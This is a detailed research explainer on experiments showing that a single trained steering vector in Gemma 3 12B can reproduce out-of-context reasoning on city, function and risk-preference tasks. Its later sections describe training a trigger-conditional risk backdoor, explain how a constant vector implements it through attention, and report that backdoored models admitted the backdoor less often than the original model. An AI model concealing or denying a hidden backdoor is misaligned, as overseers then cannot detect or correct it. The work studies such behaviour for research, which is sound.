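# Atticus Wang's experiments on training steering vectors to reproduce out-of-context reasoning

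## Out-of-context reasoning and the finding that prompted the experiments

Fine-tuning a language model on narrow data sometimes gives it knowledge that no single training example contains, and the model can use that knowledge to answer different kinds of questions. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that in several known cases, adding one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activations, with every weight frozen, is often enough to produce the same effect. The work came partly out of MATS, a training programme for AI alignment researchers, and they presented it at a 2025 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML.

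Out-of-context reasoning (OOCR) occurs when a model uses what its training data jointly imply to answer questions unlike that data, with none of the data in the prompt. In one example, researchers fine-tune a chat model, which means training it further on a small special-purpose dataset. The dataset consists of thousands of short exchanges about a place codenamed "City 50337", with facts such as that it is 11,800 kilometres from Santiago or that it lies north of Kinshasa. No exchange gives the city's real name, and no single distance is enough to identify it, but together they fit only Paris. The researchers then start a new conversation containing none of those facts and ask which country City 50337 is in, or what people like to eat there. A fair share of the time, the model gives the answer that is right for Paris.

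Berglund and colleagues introduced the term in 2023, in *Taken out of context*, with an easier case, where the relevant fact appeared explicitly in the training data. They fine-tuned a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one named Pangolin that speaks German, and the model replied in German when they prompted it as Pangolin. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, now uses the term for any conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when none of that reasoning appears in the context window (the text a model has before it as it answers). By this definition, a model also reasons out of context if it immediately names the Nobel laureate in literature for the year Taylor Swift was born. The hidden city is an example of the kind Evans calls inductive, or "connecting the dots". Evans suggests that some of the reasoning in such cases may happen during training, as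 the model learns to compress the data. If so, it makes sense to look at what training changed inside the model.

### The four tasks

Two of the tasks that Wang and colleagues studied come from *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024). Treutlein and colleagues worried that a developer might censor every explicit statement of a dangerous fact in the training data and still leave enough hints for a model to piece it together.

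In the first task, Locations, Treutlein and colleagues hid five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) behind random five-digit codenames. Their system prompt described a GPS company that encodes the world's cities by ID, so the model only had to learn which real city each codename stood for. Every training question was about a distance or a compass direction. To block easy solutions, they used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, shifted each distance by a random amount of up to 200 kilometres, and rounded the result to the nearest hundred. Combining 500 known cities, two kinds of question and five phrasings of each gave 5,000 training points per hidden city. Comparisons among the hidden cities added 45 more for each, bringing the total to 25,225.

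They fine-tuned ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, each with its own set of codenames. On new distance questions of the same kind, the models were off by 283 kilometres on average. Asked which city a codename stood for, they named the right one 56% of the time. On multiple-choice questions about local food, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the wrong answers, they put 57% of their probability on the right dish. Showing GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt, with no fine-tuning, did no better than the baseline. The choice of famous cities mattered, because when the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned models settled on Istanbul, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities in the data.

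The second task, Functions, is similar but uses arithmetic instead of geography. Each codename is a string of six random letters that stands for one of 19 simple functions, such as x + 14 or the remainder on division by 2. Each training example is a few lines of Python that import the function and print its value at some integer between -99 and 98, and the model has to predict the output. Treutlein and colleagues used 96,000 such examples, none of which contained a definition of a function. About half were plain input-output pairs, and the rest used eight of the functions in sums and compositions.

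Afterwards GPT-3.5 could write a correct definition for most of the simple functions, and could work out a function's input from its output. It struggled with the more complex affine functions, which multiply the input by one constant and add another. Results were erratic even among the simple functions. The models gave the right definition of x - 1 about 65% of the time but showed no sign of OOCR on x + 5, where they often answered with some other small constant. Wang and colleagues' main example, 3x + 2, is affine.

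Treutlein and colleagues had access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so they could see the models' inputs and outputs but not their internal computations. They said that studying how models learn and represent the hidden values would be an interesting next step.

The other two tasks come from *Tell me about yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) and concern a disposition of the model itself. The training data for Risky/Safe Behavior are 288 multiple-choice questions. One offers a choice between two memes to post, one that will certainly get 100 likes and one that will get either 1,000 or none. One copy of the model learns to always choose the gamble, and another learns to always choose the certain outcome. The gamble is sometimes option A and sometimes option B, and is never labeled as risky.

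The test questions are about the model's own character. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which reused the task, gives sample questions, such as whether the model prefers risk or safety and where it would place itself on a scale from 0 (completely risk-averse) to 100 (completely risk-seeking). A model shows OOCR here if it was trained only on choices and its description of itself matches them.

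Risk Backdoor adds the condition that the model should gamble when a particular trigger text is in the prompt and play safe otherwise. A behaviour trained to appear only with a trigger is called a backdoor. Wang and colleagues tested whether the model reports having one, and every method they tried did poorly.

For each task, they measured validation and test accuracy separately. Validation accuracy is the model's accuracy on unseen examples of the training task, such as a new pair of memes. Test accuracy is its accuracy on a different set of questions that test for OOCR, which a model can fail even when its validation accuracy is very high.

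### Steering vectors and LoRA

Wang and colleagues ran all four tasks on Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download, inspect and alter. Like other current language models, it is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer computes an output from this vector and adds it back in. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions, while the MLP block processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

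Since the layers work by addition, an experimenter can intervene by adding a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's activations at a chosen layer and chosen token positions. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the word "Love" and then on the word "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the second set from the first. When they added the resulting vector, the model continued the words "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. A vector for weddings, added at the most effective layer of the small model GPT-2-XL, made it write about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without the vector. Researchers can also find a steering vector by gradient descent, the same step-by-step error reduction that trains the model's weights.

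LoRA looks like a very different sort of intervention. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it as a cheap way to fine-tune large models. Let W be one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all d × k entries. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices next to it: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. For an input x the adapted layer computes

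h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

where α is a constant that sets the strength of the addition. This leaves only r(d + k) numbers to train. B starts at zero, so at the outset the adapter (the trained pair of matrices) adds nothing.

In the extra term (α/r)BAx, A maps the input x to r numbers, and B uses them as weights on its r columns. The adapter can therefore only add a mixture of r fixed vectors, but the weights can change from token to token. If r were 1, it could only add varying amounts of a single vector. Wang and colleagues set r to 64 and α to 32. With 64 directions, the adapter can do different things at different tokens, and nothing in the method forces it to behave like a steering vector.

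### One layer and one direction

Engels ran the Risky/Safe and Risk Backdoor experiments and first noticed that an adapter on one layer is enough for OOCR and that such an adapter seems to amount to a steering vector. Wang and Clive-Griffin ran the Locations and Functions experiments. Neel Nanda was the primary supervisor. The paper's contributions note also credits an "SE" with regular ideas and feedback on the risk experiments. No author has those initials, so this is presumably a slip for Senthooran Rajamanoharan.

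Wang and colleagues put adapters only on MLP blocks. In the full version, they adapted all three weight matrices of the MLP block in every layer. In the reduced version, they adapted only the down projection, the matrix that produces the block's output, in a single layer.

On Risky/Safe Behavior, a single adapter did as well as adapters on all layers when placed at roughly layers 20 to 30, with a peak around layer 22. It did better on Functions and Locations, where adapters on all layers showed negligible OOCR. A single adapter reached high test accuracy on the function 3x + 2 throughout the early and early-middle layers (layer 2 was best) and a modest score on the hidden city of Tokyo at layers 14 to 16. Wang and colleagues think the single adapter probably did better because it avoids overfitting to the training set.

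That result limits what the later experiments can explain. For Functions and Locations, there is no successful all-layer fine-tune of Gemma to analyze, and the GPT-3.5 models that did generalize in 2024 cannot be inspected. On these tasks, Wang and colleagues could examine only how a one-layer adapter produces OOCR, and a fine-tune that succeeded by changing many layers at once might work differently.

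One layer seems to be enough, at least for the risk task. Bozoukov and colleagues later reduced the adapter to rank 1 on a single down projection in Gemma 2 9B, an older and smaller model. They still classed every answer to the self-report questions as self-aware, the same score as with a rank-32 adapter on all layers.

To see what the single adapter was doing, Wang and colleagues looked at the vector it adds at each token position, which is the output of the MLP block with the adapter minus the output without it. They collected this vector at the last 20 tokens of two texts. One was the first training example of the task. The other had nothing to do with any task: a passage of naval history about Nelson's long pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet before Trafalgar. (They left out the earliest tokens, where the added vectors sometimes spike in size.)

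This gave 40 vectors per task, or 780 pairs. For each pair, in every task but Risk Backdoor, they computed the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and -1 when they point in opposite directions. Two random vectors with thousands of entries would score close to 0. In the tasks they compared, the absolute value of the similarity was almost always close to 1. So an adapter trained on gambles pushes the model's activations along nearly the same line whether the text is about gambles or about Nelson.

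The absolute value of cosine similarity ignores both the length and the sign of the vectors being compared. If u is a unit vector in the shared direction, the 780 comparisons establish that the vector added at position i is roughly sᵢu for some number sᵢ. They don't constrain sᵢ, which could be large at one token and small or negative at the next. For the adapter to add a constant vector, sᵢ would have to be about the same everywhere. Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that the fine-tuning "essentially adds a constant steering vector", and more carefully in the body of the paper that the adapter "(conditionally)" adds a vector along a single direction. "Constant vector" is an approximation, and how good it is depends on how much of the adapter's effect remains when a constant vector replaces the adapter.

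They tried this by extracting what they call a natural steering vector from each adapter in two ways. The first takes the 20 vectors that the adapter adds and finds their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. The second takes the 20 vectors from the training example, rescales each to length 1 so that no single token dominates, and averages them. Both methods give only a direction, so they set the vector's size by measuring how far the adapter's output extends along that direction at each of the last 20 tokens and taking the mean.

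On 3x + 2, both kinds of natural steering vector produced OOCR without the adapter. In the early layers their accuracy was close to the adapter's, but they varied more and generalized less well overall. Their partial success is also evidence about the missing signs. If the adapter had pushed forwards at half of the positions and equally hard backwards at the other half, the mean would have been near zero and the extracted vector would have done nothing, so the adapter must, on balance, push in one direction.

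The shortfall is harder to interpret. It may come from holding the vector constant, which would mean that the adapter's variation from token to token contributes to its performance. Or it may come from the extraction, which averages over 20 tokens to summarize an adapter that was free to vary, and does not search for the constant vector that performs best. One way to tell these apart is to train the vector directly, without the adapter.

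## How the vectors are trained and what they reproduce

Wang and colleagues trained a steering vector directly, without the adapter, using gradient descent to update only that vector.

The procedure runs as follows:

1. Freeze all of the model's weights, θ. Choose one layer and a rule that picks out token positions in each text.
2. Draw a random vector v with 3,840 entries, the width of Gemma 3 12B's residual stream, and scale it to length 1.
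3. Run the model on some training examples, adding v to the output of the MLP block at the chosen layer and positions.
4. Compute the loss, a number that falls as the model gives the training answers more probability.
5. Work backwards through the frozen layers to find how the loss depends on each entry of v, and change v slightly to reduce it.
6. Go back to step 3 with more examples.

Wang and colleagues leave the exact loss to their code. The standard one for this kind of training is the negative log-probability of the answers:

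L(v) = −(1/N) Σₙ Σₜ log p(yₙ,ₜ | xₙ, yₙ,<ₜ; θ, v)

Here N is the number of examples, xₙ is the nth prompt, yₙ,ₜ is the tth token of its answer, and yₙ,<ₜ is the answer tokens before it. The loss is computed only on the answer tokens. When the answer is a single letter, as in the choice between two memes, the inner sum has one term. A model that gives the right letter a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that example, and one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 0.01.

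For step 5 they used an 8-bit version of Adam, a common optimizer that sets the step size for each entry from running averages of its past gradients. The learning rate rose over 20 warmup steps and then fell linearly. They used no weight decay, which would have pulled v towards zero at each step, so v could keep growing as long as this reduced the loss. Their error bars cover five runs with different random seeds. They also trained the LoRA adapters without weight decay, but with LoRA's usual starting values and 5% dropout, which ignores a random 5% of the adapter's inputs at each step.

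### Adding the vector to the MLP output

Most steering work adds the vector to the residual stream. In early runs on the risk task, training seemed more stable when the vector went into the MLP output instead. The residual stream there had a norm above 3,000, so a starting vector of norm 1 would have barely changed it. The MLP output has a much smaller norm, so the same vector changes it proportionally more.

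This choice has a side effect. Gemma 3 rescales the output of each MLP block before adding it to the residual stream, using a layer norm of the type called RMSNorm. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) sets out the order of operations (MLP block, norm, addition) and the formula. If m is the block's output at some token, the residual stream normally receives

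g ⊙ m / rms(m)

where rms(m) is the root mean square of m's entries and g is a fixed list of factors, one for each entry. (A tiny constant, which prevents division by zero, is left out here.) With the steering vector, the stream receives

g ⊙ (m + v) / rms(m + v)

The difference between these two expressions depends on m, which changes from token to token. If v is short compared with m, the part of v along m has almost no effect, because it only changes m's length, which the norm undoes. The rest of v reaches the residual stream divided by rms(m). If v is much longer than m, the stream receives nearly the same vector at every steered token, whatever the block computed. So the steering vector is constant where it enters, but its effect on the residual stream varies somewhat with the input. The same norm follows the LoRA adapter on the down projection, so the comparison between the vector and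 the adapter is fair in this respect.

### Number of trained parameters

The rank-64 adapter has 320 times as many trainable numbers as the steering vector. It modifies the down projection in an MLP block of Gemma 3 12B, which turns 15,360 numbers into 3,840, so it has 64 × (3,840 + 15,360) = 1,228,800 trainable numbers. The full version of LoRA adapts three matrices of this size in every layer. Wang and colleagues give the number of layers as 46, but the published figure is 48, which brings the total to about 177 million trainable numbers. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) lists about 11.8 billion parameters for the language model, roughly three million times as many as the steering vector has.

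Unlike the adapter, though, the steering vector can add exactly the same vector to the MLP output at every chosen position. It acts as a bias, the fixed vector that many neural networks add after a matrix multiplication, except that it is trained afterwards and applied only at those positions. The model's own down projection probably has no bias, since the layer listings for two other sizes of Gemma 3 in *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) show none. The adapter has no bias either. Its contribution, (α/r)BAx, is linear in the block's internal activations x, so it can add a nearly constant vector only if A picks out a combination of those activations that stays about the same from token to token. Some of the variation in what the adapter adds may therefore come from how LoRA works, and need not be useful for the task.

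### Which tokens receive the vector

For Risky/Safe Behavior, the vector is added to every prompt, whatever its subject, but only at the last token before the model answers.

For Functions and Locations, Wang and colleagues added the vector only where the codename appears, and they call these vectors "token-conditional". On a text that never mentions City 12345, the steered model is identical to the original Gemma. An adapter operates at every token, so training has to find a setting that works across all of them. With the steering vector, the experimenters specified by hand where the missing information belongs, so gradient descent only had to find what to add there.

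The paper is not quite consistent about where the vector is added. In one passage it is added to "the codename tokens", and in another only to the last token of the codename. The wording does not settle which version produced the results. The Gemma 3 tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the number in "City 12345" takes up five tokens, and adding the vector to all of them is a considerably larger intervention than adding it only to the last digit. The last token is also the first point at which the model has processed the whole name, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

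### From training pairs to the test question

The function 3x + 2 illustrates the vector's task. In a sample question in *Connecting the Dots*, its codename is "gtipfi". A training prompt in that format imports `gtipfi` from a module called `functions` and prints its value at, say, -75, for which the correct answer is -223.

Before training, "gtipfi" means nothing to the model. During training, the model adds v at the codename in layer 2, and attention in later layers can carry the altered activations to the position where the answer begins. The loss there depends on how much probability the model gives to each token of -223. Many functions fit this one example, including x − 148 and 3x + 2, so a vector that made the model subtract 148 would do perfectly on it. The next example might give 32 as the value at 10, where subtracting 148 yields -138. Of the functions of the form ax + b, only 3x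 + 2 fits both examples. Over many examples, the updates that help at every input persist.

The vector v is the same for every input and the model's weights are frozen, so the model's existing layers must do the arithmetic by combining the input with what v adds at the codename. This makes it hard for training to succeed by storing a separate answer for each input. Training is easier if Gemma can already triple a number and add 2, and v only has to trigger that computation.

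The test prompt imports gtipfi and asks what the function does, without the inputs and outputs used in training. In the multiple-choice questions of *Connecting the Dots*, the model sees five definitions, either as Python code or in ordinary language ("Returns 3 times the input plus 2"), and must reply with a letter. The codename appears in the question, so the vector is still applied. No training example asked for a definition, and the loss did not reward v for making one available.

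### Results by task and layer

Wang and colleagues compared the learned vectors with LoRA at the best layer for each task. They plotted most of the test accuracies without printing the values, so the table shows the overall pattern rather than exact scores.

| Task | Position of the vector | Best layer | Learned vector on the test questions | LoRA on all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky/Safe Behavior | Last token before the answer | 22 | As good as LoRA or better | Succeeds |
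| Functions, 3x + 2 | Codename | 2 | As good as LoRA or better | Negligible OOCR |
| Locations, Tokyo | Codename | 15 | Modest, but as good as LoRA or better | Negligible OOCR |

On the risk task, the vector also learned the training behaviour well. In an early run at layer 22, it had higher validation accuracy than an adapter on the same layer, though that adapter had rank 4 rather than 64.

On the 3x + 2 task, vectors and adapters both produced OOCR in the early layers but did badly in the late ones. Position may explain part of this, because a vector at the codename can affect the answer only through attention in later layers, and the model then needs further layers to use that information. On the risk task, the vector is already at the position where the model produces its answer, so it can be added in a later layer and still work. Position doesn't explain the Tokyo result, where only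 layers 14 to 16 gave more than trivial accuracy, even though a vector added earlier leaves the model more layers to process it. The Tokyo result is the weakest of the three, and shows that a constant vector can sometimes get a model from distances to the name of a city, but not that it does so reliably.

The chart that compares all the tasks is captioned as using layer 22 for every single-layer result, but according to the text, it uses the best layer for each task. The caption probably describes only the risk experiments, since layer 22 would be a strange choice for a function that works best at layer 2.

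Choosing the best layer also favours the single-layer methods. Wang and colleagues appear to have picked it by accuracy on the test questions, and the best of 48 noisy scores tends to be slightly too high. LoRA on all layers involved no such choice. The effect is probably small for the risk task and the function, since neighbouring layers also do well. It matters more for Tokyo, where a band of three layers gets a modest score.

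These results help explain why the natural steering vectors did worse than the adapter on 3x + 2. The learned vector is also constant, yet it performs about as well as the adapter, so the natural vectors did not fall short because they were constant.

The natural vectors might do worse because of where they are added, and not only because of how they were extracted. Wang and colleagues describe them as unconditional, whereas the learned vectors on this task are added only at the codename. A natural vector might therefore also disturb tokens that have nothing to do with the function. Adding the natural vector only at the codename would separate the two explanations.

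### Why LoRA on all layers failed

The most surprising entries in the table are the two failures of LoRA on all layers. The larger adapter can represent any solution the smaller one can, since training could leave every matrix unchanged except one down projection. A solution that generalizes must therefore have been available, but training produced a different one.

Wang and colleagues think overfitting is the likely cause. Overfitting normally means that a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones of the same kind. In Functions, an ordinary validation set could fail to reveal it. There are only 198 possible inputs, the integers from -99 to 98, and in the original data each function appeared with each input about 13 times on average, in different wordings. A new example from the same source will therefore nearly always repeat an input and output that the model has already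 seen. A model that had memorized the 198 outputs of the function named gtipfi would get high validation accuracy without having learned what the function was. Treutlein and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 on inputs outside that range, as far as -199 and 199, which is a better check for memorization.

LoRA on all layers has 177 million trainable parameters, which is ample room for such a table of answers, while a single constant vector has very little. Overfitting is therefore a plausible explanation, but the accuracies alone don't establish it. A learning rate that suits one layer may be too high when 48 layers change together, or training may have gone on too long. Varying these settings and testing the all-layer model on inputs outside the training range would show whether it had memorized the answers or had learned the function but couldn't describe it.

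The failures also don't show that changing many layers prevents OOCR. LoRA on all layers worked on the risk task. GPT-3.5 generalized on both Functions and Locations, though OpenAI's service did not reveal which weights it was changing. Treutlein and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3, whose weights can be downloaded, on a task that required inferring hidden values of 0 or 1 from sums of several variables. Its results were similar to GPT-3.5's.

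On Functions and Locations, the one-layer adapter was the only fine-tune that succeeded, so the learned vector can be compared only with that. The risk task better supports the claim that steering vectors account for what fine-tuning does, because the all-layer fine-tune, the one-layer adapter and the vector all succeeded on it.

### What the test scores measure

Wang and colleagues measured performance on the test questions in two ways, both based only on the next token. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the correct token gets the highest score. The logit difference is the correct token's raw score minus the incorrect one's, which equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A difference of 2 means the correct token is about 7.4 times as likely as the incorrect one.

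The second measure is useful because accuracy doesn't show how strongly a model prefers the right answer. Suppose a model gives the right option in a five-way question a probability of 30% and each of the others 17.5%. If it does this on every question, its accuracy is 100%, but it would choose the right option only 30% of the time if it sampled its answers. *Connecting the Dots* reports the average probability of the correct answer, which would be 30% here. The accuracies for Gemma and the percentages for GPT-3.5 are therefore not directly comparable, even where the questions are similar.

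Accuracy is even coarser on small test sets. The early version of the risk experiment had ten questions about the model's own character, so one changed answer moved the accuracy by ten percentage points. The wording of these questions led the model towards a risky or a safe word as its next token. They also omitted the usual chat formatting, because a model given that formatting tends to reply that it is a language model and has no personality.

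A top-token score also gives credit for partial knowledge. Treutlein and colleagues included a harder test, in which GPT-3.5 had to write the function as a line of Python without being given options. They sampled five answers to each prompt, ran the code and checked whether it gave the right outputs over a range of inputs. For 3x + 2, the model had to produce both the 3 and the 2. A model that knows only that the output is roughly three times the input will choose correctly in a multiple-choice question where the other options are x + 14, x − 11 and the remainder on division by 2. If 3x is among the options, it has to know more. GPT-3.5 failed the free-form test on x + 5, where answers such as x + 2 and x + 3 count as wrong, but a model that knows only that the function adds a small number could still pick x + 5 from a list.

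Wang and colleagues use the original Gemma as their baseline. Treutlein and colleagues thought a model without fine-tuning was too easy to beat because it often refuses such questions. For most tests they used a stricter baseline, asking the fine-tuned model about a different codename and counting how often it gave the same answer anyway. A similar check for the vectors would be to add one trained on a different function and count how often the model still picks 3x + 2.

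High top-token accuracy on these tests is still evidence of OOCR, because the questions differ from the training data and the right answer depends on information that only the training data supplied. It shows that the steered model can recognize the function or the city among the options. A free-form test is needed to find out whether the model could also write a definition without options, as GPT-3.5 did for many of the simple functions.

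## How a constant vector can produce behaviour that depends on a trigger

In Functions and Locations, Wang and colleagues add the vector at the codename, so the steered model unsurprisingly treats a codename differently from other text. In Risk Backdoor, the model has to choose the risky option when the prompt contains a trigger text and the safe option when it doesn't, but they add the same vector at the last token before the answer whether or not the trigger is present. Favouring one letter wouldn't work, because the letter of the risky option varies.

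A learned steering vector and a LoRA adapter both reached a validation accuracy of about 1.0 on backdoor examples held out of training. The vector did so even though, unlike the adapter, it could not learn to add something different when the trigger was present.

### The model did not report its backdoor

In the OOCR test for this task, the researchers ask the model whether it has a backdoor. LoRA and the steering vector both failed, with lower test accuracy than the original Gemma. In an early version of the test, the researchers wrote ten questions about backdoors and presented the answers in both orders. The models with a backdoor reported a backdoor less often than both the original Gemma and a control model, whose training data contained the trigger but did not link it to the choices.

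The abstract makes the backdoor results sound better than they are. It describes how steering vectors induce OOCR, then states that the results "hold even for" backdoors, where "unconditionally adding a steering vector is sufficient". A vector is sufficient for the conditional behaviour, but no method reproduced OOCR on the Risk Backdoor task. Wang and colleagues also left this task out when they compared the directions that each adapter adds at different tokens. The vector's success therefore shows that a constant addition can implement the backdoor, but not whether the adapter implements it that way.

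Wang and colleagues attribute the failed test to a lack of OOCR rather than overfitting to the particular training examples, because validation accuracy on unseen examples was so high. They add that the failure can't show that some OOCR tasks are beyond steering vectors, since LoRA failed as well.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites the result as evidence that self-awareness degrades when a behaviour depends on a trigger. That may be true, but the two tasks being compared also differ in what the model has to report. It describes its taste for risk in the plain risk task, while in the backdoor task it has to report that its behaviour depends on something in the prompt, which could be harder for reasons unrelated to how the model stores the behaviour.

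Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o had some ability to report backdoors, and the researchers considered three explanations for the different result. Fine-tuning might shift the answers to such questions more or less at random, in which case the original success was partly luck. Gemma 3 12B might be too small. Or their code might have a bug that reversed the sign of the scores.

They had also changed the training task. Betley and colleagues trained their model to gamble with the trigger and otherwise behave as it did before, whereas Gemma was trained to play safe without the trigger. This could have affected the test directly, because admitting to a hidden backdoor sounds unsafe and a model trained towards safety might be more inclined to deny having one.

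The researchers therefore reran the experiment with the original setup. The backdoored models now reported a backdoor more often than the control model, but only as often as the original Gemma. The researchers took this to rule out a bug, but could not decide whether luck or model size was the explanation. The change also fits the idea that training towards safety had been suppressing the reports, though removing that training did not raise them above the original model's level. The rerun is weak evidence about self-report because validation accuracy was much worse, and a model that has only partly learned a backdoor has less to report.

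Small models can show some self-awareness of this kind. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced self-report on the plain risk task in the smaller Gemma 2 9B with a single steering vector. They did not test a backdoor, so a 12-billion-parameter model might still be too small to report one.

### Where the dependence on the prompt comes from

A constant vector can have different effects on different prompts because the layers after it also process the prompt. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, express this with a derivative. Let h(x) be the activations that prompt x produces at the layer where the vector b enters, and let G be the rest of the network. If α scales the vector, then for a small addition the output changes at the rate

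d/dα G(h(x) + αb) = J(h(x)) b, at α = 0

where J(h(x)) is the matrix of G's sensitivities to its inputs, evaluated at the activations for that prompt. If G were linear, J would be the same everywhere and b would have the same effect on every prompt. Transformers are far from linear, so J varies with x.

In experiments on 18 models, they trained one constant vector for each layer and added it at every token. One task was a "conditional echo", in which the model must repeat its input only when a condition holds. On this task and two others, copying the input and returning its last word, the models gave exactly the required output 87% of the time on average. They reached 83% on two tasks with arbitrary rules, such as a table that assigns a word to each letter of the alphabet. A backdoor is also an arbitrary rule, since nothing in ordinary text links the trigger to gambling. However, Wang and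 colleagues used only one vector, at one layer and one token.

The derivative shows that the effect can vary, but not which part of the model detects the trigger. The normalization layer after the addition is a poor candidate because it can rescale the vector's contribution but can't reverse its direction.

### The query-key explanation

Wang and colleagues propose that the vector works through attention. An attention head (one of several that run in parallel in a layer) computes a query, a key and a value vector from the activations at each token. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more the first token attends to the second. The second token's value is the information passed to the first.

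Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, set out how adding a fixed vector to a query changes this process. The score that token i gives to token j is

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where qᵢ is the query at token i, kⱼ is the key at token j and d is their length. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The head then outputs the average of the values, weighted by attention. If a fixed vector r is added to the query, the score becomes

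sᵢⱼ + r · kⱼ / √d

The same r therefore raises some tokens' scores more than others', depending on their keys. Raising every score by the same amount would change nothing, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. (Gemma 3 also normalizes queries and keys and rotates them according to position, which these formulas leave out.)

Applied to the backdoor, the explanation runs as follows:

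1. The steering vector enters the residual stream at the last token.
2. In later layers, some attention heads compute the last token's query from this altered stream, so the query shifts in a fixed direction.
3. If the trigger is in the prompt, its key matches the shifted query, and the last token attends to it much more than before.
4. The trigger's value happens to point towards risk already, so the extra attention moves the last token's activations in that direction and the model gambles.
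5. If the trigger is absent, no key matches the shift as well. The model plays safe, perhaps because the vector also pushes towards safety directly.

Tokens never attend to later ones, so a vector added at the last token cannot change anything at the trigger in any layer, including its key and value. Training could only find a vector that uses keys and values the original model already had.

It takes little luck for a trigger to have values that point towards risk, because the trigger has several tokens and each has a value in every head of every later layer. Gradient descent needs only a few of these values to point roughly towards risk, with keys that a shifted query can single out.

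### A toy calculation

An invented example with one attention head shows how the effect can depend on the trigger. Suppose the last token attends equally to four tokens, so each gets a weight of 0.25. One is the trigger, whose value adds 1 to a "risk score" when it receives full attention. The other three values add nothing. The model gambles if the total is above zero and plays safe if it is below.

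Now add a steering vector that raises the trigger's attention score by 4. Its weight becomes

e⁴ / (e⁴ + 3) ≈ 0.95

Suppose the vector also lowers the risk score by 0.5 directly, whatever the prompt. With the trigger present, the total is 0.95 − 0.5, or about +0.45. If an ordinary token replaces the trigger, the attention term disappears and the total is −0.5.

| Toy model | Attention to the trigger, if present | Risk score with the trigger | Risk score without it |
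|---|---|---|---|
| No steering vector | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Direct push only | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| Direct push and shifted query | 0.95 | +0.45 | −0.5 |

Compared with no steering, the same vector raises the risk score when the trigger is present and lowers it when the trigger is absent. Raising the trigger's attention score by more than ln 3, or about 1.1, would give the trigger more than half of the attention and make the total positive. In a prompt of 100 tokens with equal scores, the increase would have to exceed about 4.6.

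A small enough direct push could separate the two cases without any change in attention. With a push of −0.1, the toy model would score +0.15 with the trigger and −0.1 without it. This works only because the unsteered model already leans slightly towards risk when the trigger is present. Real questions differ in how attractive the gamble is, which could easily outweigh this small margin. Near-perfect accuracy on many questions is easier to explain if the vector widens the gap between the two scores.

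### Restoring the original queries

Wang and colleagues tested the role of attention with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They replaced the steered model's last-token queries with those from the original Gemma, from layer i through the final layer, for different values of i. They then measured how strongly the model preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one. When they replaced the queries in all the layers, the backdoor stopped working.

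The patch leaves the vector in place, so the vector can still affect the last token through the MLP blocks and through the value that the last token passes to itself. Since the vector never changed the keys of earlier tokens, restoring the queries also restores the last token's attention scores for those tokens. In the toy model, the trigger's weight would fall back to 0.25 while the direct push remained, for a total of −0.25, and the model would play safe despite the trigger. The result is good evidence that the backdoor depends on changes in what the last token attends to.

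Restoring the queries gives much less evidence about the values. The trigger's value might point towards risk, as Wang and colleagues suggest, or it might carry a neutral signal that the trigger is present, which later MLP blocks turn into a preference for the gamble when the steering vector is also there. Restoring the queries would disable the backdoor in either case. The patch also covers every head in the chosen layers, so it doesn't establish that the extra attention goes to the trigger rather than, for instance, to the words that describe the two options.

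Wang and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. A more specific test would measure how much attention the trigger receives with and without the vector. Another would check whether the trigger's value vectors, once the head writes them to the residual stream, point in the direction that makes the model gamble. Replacing only those value vectors with ones from a neutral text would then show whether the backdoor depends on them.

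### Steering that does not depend on attention scores

Other research suggests that steering often works with little change in attention. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, found that freezing attention scores in three other models reduced the effect of steering by only 8.83% on average. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for vectors trained to improve reasoning, one of which worked just as well when added after a layer's attention as before it.

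These findings are compatible with the patching test because a backdoor, unlike ordinary steering, requires information about the prompt. An ordinary steering vector pushes the model towards the same behaviour on every prompt, so it can act through the MLP blocks or the values without changing the attention scores. With a backdoor, the right answer depends on whether the trigger appears earlier in the prompt, and the last token can get that information only through attention.

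The vector's effect also depends on where it is added. Cheng and colleagues added their vector at every token, which changes the values throughout the prompt. If every value gains the same vector u, the head's output also gains u, however the head distributes its attention, because the attention weights add up to 1. This still happens when the attention scores are frozen. A vector added only at the last token doesn't change the earlier values, so it can increase the trigger's contribution to the head's output only by changing how much attention the trigger receives.

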